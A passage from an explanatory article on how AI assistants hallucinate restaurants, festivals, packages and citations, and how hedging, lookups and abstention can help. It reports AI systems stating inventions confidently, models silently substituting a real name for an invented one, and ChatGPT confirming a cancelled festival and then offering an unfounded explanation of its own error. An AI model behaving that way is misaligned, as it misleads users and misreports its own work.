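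Five restaurants are far too few for a test, and the calibration error also depends on how researchers choose the groups. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) adds that the measure comes from classification tasks and misses much of what goes wrong when a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help. Yona and colleagues prefer a curve showing how many correct answers a model must withhold to reach each error rate.

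### Matching the model or matching the world

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while a faithful hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the claim is true. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces this idea of faithfulness and a way to measure it.

Suppose an assistant answers that the Old Mill restaurant opens on Mondays. Researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times, and eight of the answers contradict the first. The model's internal confidence is then 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Next, they estimate how confident the sentence sounds, measured as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. "It opens on Mondays" might rate 1.0 and "I think it opens on Mondays" 0.7. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two numbers,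 averaged over all the claims in the answer, so the flat version scores 0.6 and the hedged one 0.9. The score doesn't depend on when the restaurant actually opens. Needless hedging also lowers it, because saying "maybe" about something the model repeats every time creates a gap.

The 2024 study tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions, one of which included many obscure subjects. Its summary score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because none of them hedged. When the prompt told them to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, and the hedges were only weakly related to the models' internal confidence.

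Those models are old, but *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how well models monitor themselves, concludes that leading models still largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully. It also reports consistent improvement from prompts that tell a model it is good at judging its own uncertainty, and from training that rewards it for judging its own accuracy well.

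Recommendations need a small change to the method. If a model names 20 different restaurants in 20 attempts, the answers don't contradict each other, because the town may have 20 good restaurants. Researchers would have to ask about the Old Mill by name to learn how sure the model is that it exists.

### The argument for faithful hedges

In 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that faithful hedging is a more realistic aim than eliminating errors. They think models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, not by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. Until that changes, a model can avoid most errors only by withholding many right answers. Even with the best confidence signals in the results they collected, a model that cut its errors from 25% to 5% would also withhold about 28% of its right answers.

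Hedging lets a model avoid choosing between withholding uncertain answers and stating them as facts. Suppose a model has 60% internal confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Withholding all 100 loses the 60 right answers, and stating them all flatly presents 40 errors as facts. Hedging all 100 gives the user the 60 right answers, along with a warning that any given answer could be wrong. Yona and colleagues consider this achievable because the model only has to recognize and express its own uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing whether the answer is right. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged error doesn't count as one.

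A traveller might object that they need to know whether the restaurant is there, not whether the model would name it again. Yona and colleagues accept that a model can be sure and wrong. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. But these mistakes may be common among recommended items. The five coding models described earlier shared many invented package names, and if all five invent a name, each would probably invent it again.

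Suppose a model gives consistent answers about 70 of 100 restaurants, 63 of which exist, and inconsistent answers about the other 30, 12 of which exist. If it hedges only on those 30, its hedges faithfully reflect its uncertainty, and they help the user tell restaurants with a 40% chance of existing from those with a 90% chance. But in the earlier example of the distant restaurant, phoning first was worthwhile at any chance below 95%. The user should therefore phone about the other 70 too, even though the lack of a hedge suggests there is no need.

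Faithful hedges still have value despite this objection, but they need to be calibrated as well. If a developer learns that only 90% of the restaurants a model is sure about exist, they can have the assistant suggest calling ahead even when the model is sure. A more optimistic objection is that models may contain better signals of truth than researchers have yet extracted. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal covers all obscure facts.

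### One hedge for one claim

Many assistants display a warning that they can make mistakes. Suppose an assistant suggests 100 restaurants, 70 of which are real, and the warning appears under all 100. A restaurant with the warning still has a 70% chance of being real. If the assistant instead hedges 24 of the 30 invented restaurants and 14 of the 70 real ones, a hedged restaurant has a 37% chance of being real (14 of 38), and an unhedged one has about a 90% chance (56 of 62).

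A general warning can teach newcomers that assistants make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But someone who already knows about those limits learns nothing about a particular restaurant from the warning.

Even a hedge on one restaurant can be too vague. "I'm not certain about the Old Mill" could mean that the place may not exist, that it may have closed, that the menu may have changed, or that the user may not like it. These doubts call for different responses. A map search can show whether the restaurant exists, a phone call can confirm that it's open and what it serves, and a question about the user's tastes can help predict whether they'll like it. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that a single confidence score is not enough because a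 model can be unsure for different reasons, such as an ambiguous request or a missing fact.

Asking a model "How confident are you?" can cause the same confusion. In the catalogue audit described earlier, the models' ratings seemed to reflect how well an item suited the user, not whether it existed. A model might put 85% next to the Old Mill because the user wanted somewhere quiet, and the user would naturally think the restaurant probably exists. Models also tend to give high numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

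A true-or-false question about a single claim leaves less room for misunderstanding. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o mini trivia questions with its own answers, asked whether each answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one about 78% of the time. The developer would ask the model whether the town has a restaurant called the Old Mill and, separately, whether it opens on Mondays. The resulting probabilities might be unreliable, given this model's weak results in the map test, but each would apply to the intended claim.

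The assistant then has to put the number into words, and models use these words inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the average internal confidence behind phrases such as "I think" for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one set was off by about 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets. "I think" may therefore stand for a different level of confidence in an answer about films than in one about restaurants.

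Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across sets, but largely because they were surer when they didn't hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An assistant would do better to use plain statements and one clear kind of hedge than a fine scale from "possibly" to "very likely".

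### Three versions of one recommendation

The visitor from the first section wants a quiet restaurant for Monday evening that is safe for a guest with coeliac disease. Suppose the assistant has good evidence that the Old Mill exists and is quiet, but only an old review to go on for its opening days and menu. An overconfident answer would be:

> The Old Mill is a charming family-run restaurant on the harbour, open every evening, with a full gluten-free menu. It's the perfect spot for a quiet Monday dinner.

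The visitor has no way of knowing that the opening days and the menu are much less certain than the location. Hedging everything hides the difference just as well:

> You might like the Old Mill, which I believe may be a family-run restaurant near the harbour. It could be fairly quiet, it may be open on Mondays, and it possibly has some gluten-free dishes. I may be wrong about any of this, so you may want to verify all the details before you go.

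A better answer hedges the two doubtful claims that could spoil the evening and gives the quickest way to settle them:

> The Old Mill, a small restaurant on the harbour, is usually quiet. I'm not sure whether it opens on Mondays or whether it can cook safely for someone with coeliac disease. I'd call the number on its map listing to ask about both before you set out.

This version is slightly shorter than the second and drops the claim that a family runs the place, because the visitor's plans don't depend on it. Looking for the map listing also protects the visitor if the assistant is wrong that the restaurant exists. If the assistant seriously doubted that, it should start by telling the visitor to look for the restaurant on a map, because the opening days don't matter until someone has found it.

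Confidence displays usually leave out what the user should do next. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on long answers from language models, notes that signs of uncertainty can help people notice a problem, but people must still work out in limited time which doubts matter and what to do about them.

### How readers judge confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an answer's wording how likely it is to be right. In experiments with 301 people in the United States, each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had information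 about their reliability that their explanations did not convey to readers.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers most when the explanation began with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. This may partly explain why the Peruvian canyon was convincing, since its description was full of adjectives.

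When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. A diner who is warned that a restaurant's opening hours are uncertain is better off, because they can call the restaurant to check.

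Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for different openings in a simulated trivia task. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". If an assistant says "I'm not sure, maybe it's the Old Mill", most people may ignore the suggestion, even if the restaurant is 70% likely to exist.

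### Whether hedges make people check

In a 2023 experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers had no hedges, people agreed with the system 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. When half of the answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Agreement also fell and accuracy also rose with impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", but these changes were too small to rule out chance.

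In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The experimenters placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong. The benefit must have come from people becoming more careful, not from learning which answers to distrust. Participants without an AI system got 74.2% right, so the hedges mostly undid the harm caused by the system's wrong answers.

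Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar design in 2026 and found that showing uncertainty can also discourage checking. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI system's answers, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

When each step had a score, people clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The researchers suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of consulting other sources. Shading individual words raised agreement with the system from 67.4% to 73.0%, but none of the displays made people more accurate.

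More detailed confidence information is therefore not automatically better, so putting a percentage beside every claim about a restaurant may not help users. The experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of presentation, because each of the three groups saw a different display (a bar, a diagram or coloured text). The confidence scores also came from ordinary methods that are often overconfident. None of the displays included instructions on what to check or how, unlike the third version of the Old Mill answer. Whether such instructions lead more people to phone a restaurant remains to be tested.

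### Travellers who learn of an error

Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, tested a situation closer to that of a traveller with bad advice. In their first experiment, 1,004 students at a Spanish university looked at ChatGPT's suggestions for three days in Barcelona. About half also read that a suggested restaurant called "Gourmet" did not exist, that two sights were not close together, and that a suggested route was inadvisable. These students rated the advice as less accurate than the others did (3.93 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Reading about the errors had no significant direct effect on their intention to follow the itinerary, but it lowered that intention indirectly by reducing trust.

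Surprisingly, knowing that a restaurant was missing didn't put more people off. But the students weren't going to Barcelona, and the added text pointed out the errors, so the experiment can't show whether travellers would have spotted them.

In the second experiment, 241 students also read a message about how a friend's trip planned with ChatGPT had turned out. Their intention to follow the advice averaged 4.94 after a good outcome and 3.33 after a bad one, such as arriving at a closed restaurant. The paper also concludes that an error and a bad outcome do extra damage together. It calls this interaction significant, but the p-value was 0.183, a result that chance could easily produce.

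Neither experiment included a hedge, and Rejón-Guardia and colleagues leave disclaimers to future research. Their results suggest that people hold a bad experience against an assistant more than they do an error on the page. A developer who wants to keep users' trust therefore has some reason to warn them before they travel.

### Do hedges make answers less useful?

Users may well prefer an assistant that sounds sure. In the 2023 experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, even though they got more questions right when it hedged. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may build in such preferences, because people who rate answers tend to favour long, detailed explanations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe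 or the user sounded anxious, which is when a traveller would most need to hear about a doubt.

Yona and colleagues reply that hedges needn't get in the way if the assistant hedges only a particular date or line of code. The complaint is fair when applied to the version of the Old Mill answer that hedges everything, but much weaker when applied to the third version, which gives the visitor a restaurant, a reason to choose it and two questions to ask.

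The number of hedges matters to a traveller who has a 50-claim itinerary and time to check three claims. Suppose five of the claims are false. If the assistant hedges all 50 or none, a traveller who checks three at random will catch 0.3 false claims on average. If it hedges ten, including four of the false ones, a traveller who checks three of those ten at random will catch 1.2 on average.

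## Checking that an item exists before recommending it

An assistant with web access can do much of this checking before it answers, so the traveller needs the three checks only for questions that require a phone call. In the example of the distant restaurant, a quick and reliable lookup was worth more than naming the place without a caveat, hedging or declining. A lookup's reliability depends on where the assistant searches and how it decides that a result matches.

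### From candidates to an answer

For the visitor who wants a quiet restaurant for Monday evening with a coeliac guest, the assistant should start with more candidates than it needs, because some will fail the check. About 70% of candidates passed the imperfect check in the earlier example, so starting with five gives it an 83% chance of keeping at least three. It can take the names from memory or from a map search of the harbour area. The map search is safer in an obscure town, because every name it returns already has a record.

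The assistant looks up each name in the most authoritative record it can reach, usually the one kept by the people responsible for the item. For example, a restaurant's own website is better evidence than a travel blog. Asking the same model whether the restaurant exists doesn't count as a lookup, because the answer comes from the same memory as the suggestion.

The assistant should then check that the search result is the item it meant to recommend. A search for "The Old Boathouse" may return the Boathouse Café two towns away, since search engines are built to return close matches. The assistant should therefore match a second detail as well as the name, such as a restaurant's street, a surgeon's speciality, a product's model number or a paper's first author. Requiring every author to match would reject many real papers, because models often get the later authors wrong. But matching the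 identifier alone could accept a fabricated paper, since one of the fabrications that İlter confirmed had the real number of a famous paper.

Evidence that the item is still there could be a recent review, a shop's stock status or this year's festival programme. The assistant should keep what it found for each claim:

| Claim about the Old Mill | Evidence | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Map listing with an address and photographs | Current | Confirmed |
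| It is the one by the harbour | The address matches; the other Old Mill is 40 km inland | Current | Confirmed |
| It is still in business | Diners' reviews | Two weeks ago | Confirmed |
| It opens on Mondays | Open on the map listing, closed on its own website | Undated | Conflicting |
| It can cook safely for a coeliac guest | One review mentions gluten-free bread | 2023 | Not confirmed |

With this record, the assistant can name the Old Mill plainly, link to the listing, and tell the visitor to call to ask about Mondays and the menu. If the visitor later complains, the developer can use the record to see whether the assistant misread a page or the page was wrong.

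When a candidate fails, the assistant can propose another, but the replacement may be no better. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) had a small coding model, Llama 3.1 8B, try again whenever their program flagged a package name as suspicious. The model needed a second attempt on 114 of 300 requests, and only 28 of those attempts produced code without a flagged name. A larger model from the same family then tried 85 of the remaining requests and succeeded on 14. An assistant should therefore check replacements as strictly as the original candidates and be ready to give a shorter list.

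### Which record to search

The kind of item determines which record is best to check and what a missing entry means. In the table, "DOI" means a paper's permanent identifier.

| Item | Where to look | What a missing entry suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Its own website and a map | In a city, that it has closed or never existed; in a village, very little |
| Product | The maker's site, then retailers' listings | Missing from one shop, only that the shop doesn't sell it; missing from the maker's site, that it is discontinued or invented |
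| Specialist | The professional register for that country or state | Where registration is compulsory, that the name is wrong or the person may not practise there; elsewhere, little |
| Paper | A DOI index, then a title search in a second database | A dead DOI shows only that the DOI is wrong; a missing title is strong evidence against a recent journal article and weaker evidence against an old book chapter |
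| Software package | The registry that the install command uses | That the command will fail, though the package may be there under another name |
| Event | The organiser's announcement for this year | Little months ahead, a great deal in the final week |

A missing entry is strong evidence against an item only if the record lists nearly all real items of its kind. Suppose a surgeon and a village restaurant each have a 70% chance of being real, and that 10% of invented names match an entry in either record. If the medical register contains 99.5% of real surgeons, failing to find the surgeon lowers the chance to about 1%. If the map contains only 60% of real village restaurants, failing to find the restaurant lowers the chance to about 51%. The assistant should leave out the surgeon, but the missing entry is much weaker evidence against the restaurant.

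A matching entry settles only existence. As in the earlier examples, the surgeon's speciality and the paper's relevance still need checking.

### Restricting the answer to a catalogue

A shop with a complete list of its products can prevent its assistant from recommending products that aren't on it. Liao and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *Avoid Recommending Out-of-Domain Items*. With RecLM-ret, the model signals where a recommendation should go, and a search step inserts the catalogue item that best fits the request. With RecLM-cgen, the model writes the title, but a program blocks any word that wouldn't continue a title in the catalogue.

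Suppose a town's restaurant catalogue contains the Old Mill and the Old Forge. When the model has written "The Old", the program allows "Mill" and "Forge" but blocks "Boathouse", even if the model gives it a high probability. Once the name is complete, the model can write freely again. In tests on three recommendation datasets, RecLM-cgen recommended nothing outside the catalogue, and its recommendations were more accurate than RecLM-ret's.

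The method guarantees only that the name is in the catalogue. If the Old Forge closed last winter and nobody has updated the list, the assistant can still recommend it. The method also doesn't restrict the description, so the model may say the Old Mill has a gluten-free menu when it doesn't. The item may also not suit the user. The test with numbered films showed that a model's choices can be valid but hardly better than chance.

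Blocking a name can also hide a useful warning. If an assistant proposes the Old Boathouse and then finds no record of it, the failed lookup suggests that the model's information about this town is unreliable. If the program steers the model to the Old Mill instead, the user sees a real restaurant and no sign of the problem, though the description may be one the model would have given the Old Boathouse. A user who asks for live jazz on a Monday may also get a restaurant without it, unless the developer lets the model answer that nothing fits.

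Complete catalogues rarely exist outside shops. No list contains every restaurant, for example, so a general assistant has to search and match what it finds. Even when every product is real, the assistant can get the details wrong. OpenAI launched a shopping research tool in ChatGPT in November 2025 and tested it by counting how many recommended products met the shopper's requirements, such as price, colour and material. The tool did better than ordinary ChatGPT search, but a large share of the products it recommended still didn't meet the requirements. OpenAI warned that prices and availability could be wrong and advised shoppers to confirm them on the seller's site.

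### How much a passed check proves

When a check accepts an invented item, the assistant will name that item with more confidence than before. Let p be the chance that the item is real before the check, r the share of real items that pass, and f the share of invented items that pass. For an item that passes, the chance becomes

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In the earlier example, r was 0.95 and f was 0.10, so a pass raised the chance that the item exists from 0.7 to about 0.96. If half of the invented items pass, so that f is 0.5, the chance rises only to (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.82.

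For the distant restaurant, the assistant can leave out the hedge at 0.96 but should include it at 0.82, where naming the restaurant plainly is worth only about 0.8, compared with about 6.2 if the assistant adds a hedge and the user phones. An assistant that assumes f is 0.10 when it is 0.50 will leave out a warning that the user needs.

Developers can estimate f by running the check on names they have invented, but randomly invented names may be too easy to reject. The names that cause trouble are ones that other people have already put on the web. A single false claim can reach the web through several sources, as happened with a Romanian fish soup festival in September 2026.

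### The Jurilovca fish soup festival

Jurilovca is a village in Tulcea County, near the Danube Delta. Many of its people are Lipovans, descendants of Russian Old Believers, and its festival celebrates their sour fish soup. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) reports that the festival began in 2009 as a local party for 200 people. By 2023, cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons. The town hall, which organises the festival, did not hold it in 2026. According to Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026), the town hall had moved the money to other parts of the local budget.

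Travel agencies sold trips to the festival anyway. Maszol's *Bedőltek a ChatGPT-nek* (2026) reports that their posters began to appear on social media in early summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. The mayor, Eugen Ion, said none of the agencies had called the town hall to ask. When his staff told them to stop, some apologised and others withdrew their trips without apologising. A few insisted they knew better than the organisers because they had seen the festival on the internet.

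On the weekend of 5 and 6 September, more than ten coaches arrived, along with many people in their own cars. Several visitors had checked the poster by asking ChatGPT, and they told the mayor that it had confirmed the festival. Sîrbu (2026) reports in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* that the town hall then asked ChatGPT too, and it answered that the festival was taking place that weekend, on 4 and 5 September. The outcome seems to have been milder than in Peru, since the headings in Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) suggest that the tourists stayed in the village.

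Reports differ on how many people came. Sîrbu writes of hundreds and Europa FM of thousands. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also gives "thousands", but an AI system wrote that summary from news reports, so it isn't independent support. Digi24 reports 10 to 15 coaches, which would have carried 500 to 750 people at about 50 seats each. Nobody seems to have counted the cars. It is unclear how many visitors relied on ChatGPT, since agencies had sold trips to the festival without its help.

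The cause of ChatGPT's mistake is uncertain. When Ion asked, it replied that it had taken commercial pages as confirmation and overlooked the lack of an official announcement. Such pages advertise events like a "2026" Jurilovca festival in order to sell trips. This explanation fits the known facts, but a model can write a plausible explanation for a mistake without having any record of what caused it. Europa FM reports instead that ChatGPT gave the dates of the 2025 festival. That is hard to reconcile with Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026), which reports that the suspension began in 2025. Also, 4 and 5 September 2025 were a Thursday and a Friday.

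The reports also disagree about whether the town hall had announced that there would be no festival. Adevărul reports that it had. In the post that Sîrbu quotes, however, Ion said that the town hall had not announced the festival, and concluded from this that there was none. If a cancellation notice existed, an assistant could have found it with an ordinary search. A missing announcement is much harder to detect, because a search engine returns only pages that exist. The assistant would have had to work out who organises the festival, look at that organiser's pages, and notice that they didn't announce this year's festival.

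That silence would have been strong evidence that the festival was not on. Suppose the assistant starts with a 70% chance that the festival is on, and that in 98% of festival years the town hall has announced it by the week before. Finding no announcement lowers the chance to about 4%. The posters deserved far less weight, because the agencies advertised the trips without checking whether the festival was on. The posters' conflicting dates should also have been a warning.

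### When the web repeats an invention

The Jurilovca festival was a real event in other years, but a tour company in Tasmania advertised an attraction that had never existed. According to the travel news site Travel Tomorrow, an AI-written blog on the Tasmania Tours website promoted the "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a peaceful forest retreat with mineral-rich water and listed them among the state's seven best hot spring experiences for 2026.

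Weldborough has no hot springs, and its river is so cold that people prospecting for tin and sapphires wear wetsuits in it. Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, said that "droves" of visitors had come looking for the springs, and many were angry after a long drive to a remote town. The company behind the blog, which described itself as a legitimate business, admitted that its AI had "messed up completely" and took the page down. A search might not have exposed the error while the page was up, because an assistant could have found a detailed description of the springs on the site of a real Tasmanian tour operator.

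A false event listing can spread widely even if no AI assistant repeats it. In October 2024, a website that publishes AI-generated news announced a nonexistent Halloween parade in Dublin, supposedly by the arts group Macnas. According to Euronews (2024), the story spread through search engine optimisation to several news and social media sites, and thousands of people lined the route from Parnell Square to Temple Bar. It is unknown whether any assistant recommended the parade.

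An assistant that counts pages would have found the parade well supported. Suppose a single web page about an event is weak evidence, appearing for 95% of real events and 50% of invented ones. If the event had a 70% chance of being real, one page would raise that to 82%. Ten pages whose writers had each confirmed the event independently would raise it above 99.9%, but ten pages copied from one press release would leave it at 82%, because they all depend on the same source. The assistant should therefore trace the pages to their source before counting them, and look for a first-hand source. For the parade, that was Macnas, and for the springs, it was the hotel in Weldborough or any map with visitors' photographs.

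### Package names that someone has registered

A registry lookup can confirm that a software package exists but not that it is safe, because anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish harmful code under one of them, a tactic known as slopsquatting. The invented name then passes the lookup, and a programmer who installs the package runs the attacker's code.

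Raj and Sahu's August 2026 study seems to show that checking whether a package exists often isn't enough. Their program checked 823 package names in AI-generated code and flagged 179 as hallucinated. Only 89 of those were missing from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The program flagged the other 90 because their entries looked suspicious, but they were registered, so a simple registry lookup would have passed them.

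That finding needs several caveats. The flags were based mainly on how many people maintained a package and whether its entry linked to the code-sharing site GitHub, so a flag doesn't prove that a package is fake, let alone harmful. The 90 flags also include many repeats. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of them and probably wasn't invented. Like "cv2", it is the name programmers correctly use in their code for a package registered under another name, which for "pil" is Pillow. The same is true of "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage". These five names and "pil" make up 54 of the 90 flags. Without them, 36 of 125 flagged names were registered, or 29%.

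Raj and Sahu had a list for translating such names, but their program used it only when a name was missing from PyPI. They did this to stop an attacker from registering "cv2" and passing it off as the real package behind that name, but it caused false alarms. The study also used small models, and 105 of its 300 requests were written to provoke invented names. The small model ran out of attempts on 73% of the requests in the most provocative group, but on none of the data engineering tasks.

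Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found much less of this. They collected 1,734 pieces of code from six models. On realistic tasks, the models invented almost no packages after the researchers accounted for packages with two names. On 100 requests about obscure or invented libraries, checking the registry entries raised ten flags that a plain lookup would have missed, all from two recent packages that named no author. The researchers estimated only about a 30% chance that such a flag was right, and noted that both packages might be honest early-stage projects. A public database of known malicious packages listed neither.

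If a coding assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that a package is malicious, it can show the programmer the package's age and author before installing it, or look for the install command in the project's own documentation, rather than block the package. Checking the documentation also guards against a more ordinary mistake, in which the package is real and harmless but doesn't do what the programmer needs.

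### What citation checkers miss

The five citation checkers in Badalova and Mayr's test wrongly flagged some sound references and also passed some bad ones. The test included 71 sound references and 33 with problems, such as a paper that could not be found, the wrong authors or a DOI that led nowhere. The last column applies the earlier formula to the counts to give the chance that a reference is sound once it has passed, assuming it had a 70% chance beforehand.

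| Tool | Sound references passed (of 71) | Problem references passed (of 33) | Chance of being sound after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 37 | 2 | 95% |
| Hallucinator | 43 | 4 | 92% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 51 | 15 | 79% |
| HalRef | 18 | 9 | 68% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. HalRef passed about a quarter of the sound references and about a quarter of the problematic ones, so its passes were uninformative in this test. If 70% of references are sound to begin with, a reference flagged by any of these tools is still more likely to be sound than not, so an assistant that deleted every flagged reference would mostly delete good ones.

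The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change. The tools often made errors because they misread references in PDF files or missed them because of small differences in formatting. They also searched different databases. HalluCiteChecker searches only three collections, which mainly cover computing and related fields, so it would be a poor choice for checking a medical reference.

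An assistant checking its own suggestion already has the title as text, so it doesn't need to extract it from a PDF. It still needs a database that covers the field. If the title is missing from one database, the assistant should try another before dropping the paper. If it finds the title, it should open the entry and compare the authors and year before recommending the paper.

### When the assistant could not check

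Sometimes an assistant has no web access, or finds nothing, or finds pages that disagree. Each case leaves the user with a different chance that the item is real, so "I couldn't verify this" is too vague for all of them. An assistant that has not searched should make that clear:

> I can't search the web in this chat, so I'm going from memory. I think there's a restaurant called the Old Forge in the village, but I'd check a map before driving there.

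If it searched and found nothing, it should name the places where it looked, and explain how much the gap means:

> I found no map listing or website for the Old Forge. Small restaurants here often have neither, so it may still exist, but I'd call the village tourist office before setting out.

A hedged suggestion of the distant restaurant was worth making if the chance that it existed was above 20% and the user phoned first. The Old Forge still has about a 51% chance of existing after a failed map search, so it is worth mentioning with the same hedge and a phone call. A surgeon who is missing from a compulsory register is not worth mentioning even then, because the chance that they exist is only about 1%.

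Conflicting evidence is often the most useful kind to pass on, because it shows the user exactly what to ask and whom. A good answer about Jurilovca in early September would have been:

> I can't confirm that the festival is on this year. Travel agencies are advertising it for different dates, and I found no 2026 announcement from the town hall, which organises it. I suggest calling the town hall before you book.

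The assistant should also describe its checks accurately. If it read only the summaries in search results, it shouldn't say that it consulted the restaurant's website, because a user who believes that has no reason to open the site and see that the restaurant is closed on Mondays.

For a paper, a hedge protects the writer less well, because the writer may leave it out when copying the reference into a draft. An assistant that can't search a catalogue should not give a title. It can describe the kind of study that would support the claim, and suggest a database and search terms for finding one.

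## Declining to name an item, and declining too often

An assistant abstains when it doesn't name an item, or doesn't answer part of a request, because it doesn't know enough. For example, it might describe the study a writer needs without giving a title. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts "I don't know", partial answers and warnings about doubtful points as abstention.

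### Ways to abstain

Suppose a patient in a small town needs surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. The assistant can't search the web and knows little about local doctors. The patient might ask about a surgeon by name or ask for a list.

| Form of abstention | Request | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the item is unknown | Is Dr Marsh a good hand surgeon? | I don't know of a hand surgeon called Dr Marsh in your town. |
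| Offering a likely correction | Is Dr Marsh a good hand surgeon? | I don't know of a Dr Marsh, but I think there's a hand surgeon called Dr Marsden in the next town. Could you mean her? |
| Asking for context | Is Dr Marsh a good hand surgeon? | Do you know Dr Marsh's first name or hospital? Several surgeons may share that surname. |
| Giving a shorter list | Can you name five hand surgeons near me? | I can name only one with any confidence, Dr Lowe at the county hospital. |
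| Describing what to look for | Can you name five hand surgeons near me? | I can't name one reliably. Look for a registered orthopaedic or plastic surgeon who specialises in hands, and ask your family doctor for a referral. |

A correction helps only if Dr Marsden is real and the assistant says it has changed the name, since a patient could easily miss a switch from Marsh to Marsden. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tests how models answer questions about invented names, found that models sometimes substitute a real name without saying so. For example, a model asked about the nonexistent "deathinducing excitation" may instead explain the real death-inducing signaling complex.

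Some replies decline to answer but imply that the person or thing asked about exists. "Dr Marsh doesn't publish her fees" gives no fee, but it would leave a patient more convinced that there is a surgeon called Dr Marsh. Jung and Gonen still class such replies as abstentions.

### Who supplies the name

Most tests of abstention, like the earlier experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, cover questions about a named item, such as Dr Marsh, but not requests for the assistant to supply a name.

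A model can do fairly well in one situation and badly in the other. Llama 3.3 70B treated 14.8% of invented businesses, events and products as real in a test described below, but more than half of the toys it suggested in Ravikumar's audit were missing from the catalogue. The two studies measured different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

The assistant should also expect most names that users bring to be real, because users heard them somewhere. It doesn't have that reason to trust a name it has put together itself for an unfamiliar town. A direct test would be to ask the assistant for a hand surgeon in towns where the medical register shows none, and count how often it admits that it can't name one.

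### Testing models on invented names

Jung and Gonen based PhantomBench's names on those of real things. For technical terms, they replaced half the words with words from other terms or blends of them. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", for example, where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, creative works and places, they combined a common pattern with a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

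They then searched for the 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and dropped the 28.3% that appeared at least once. After thinning out overused patterns, they had 62,411 names, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were events, works and places. A name missing from Dolma can still be real. When they had a model with Google Search check a sample of 2,260, it flagged 4.6% as existing, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

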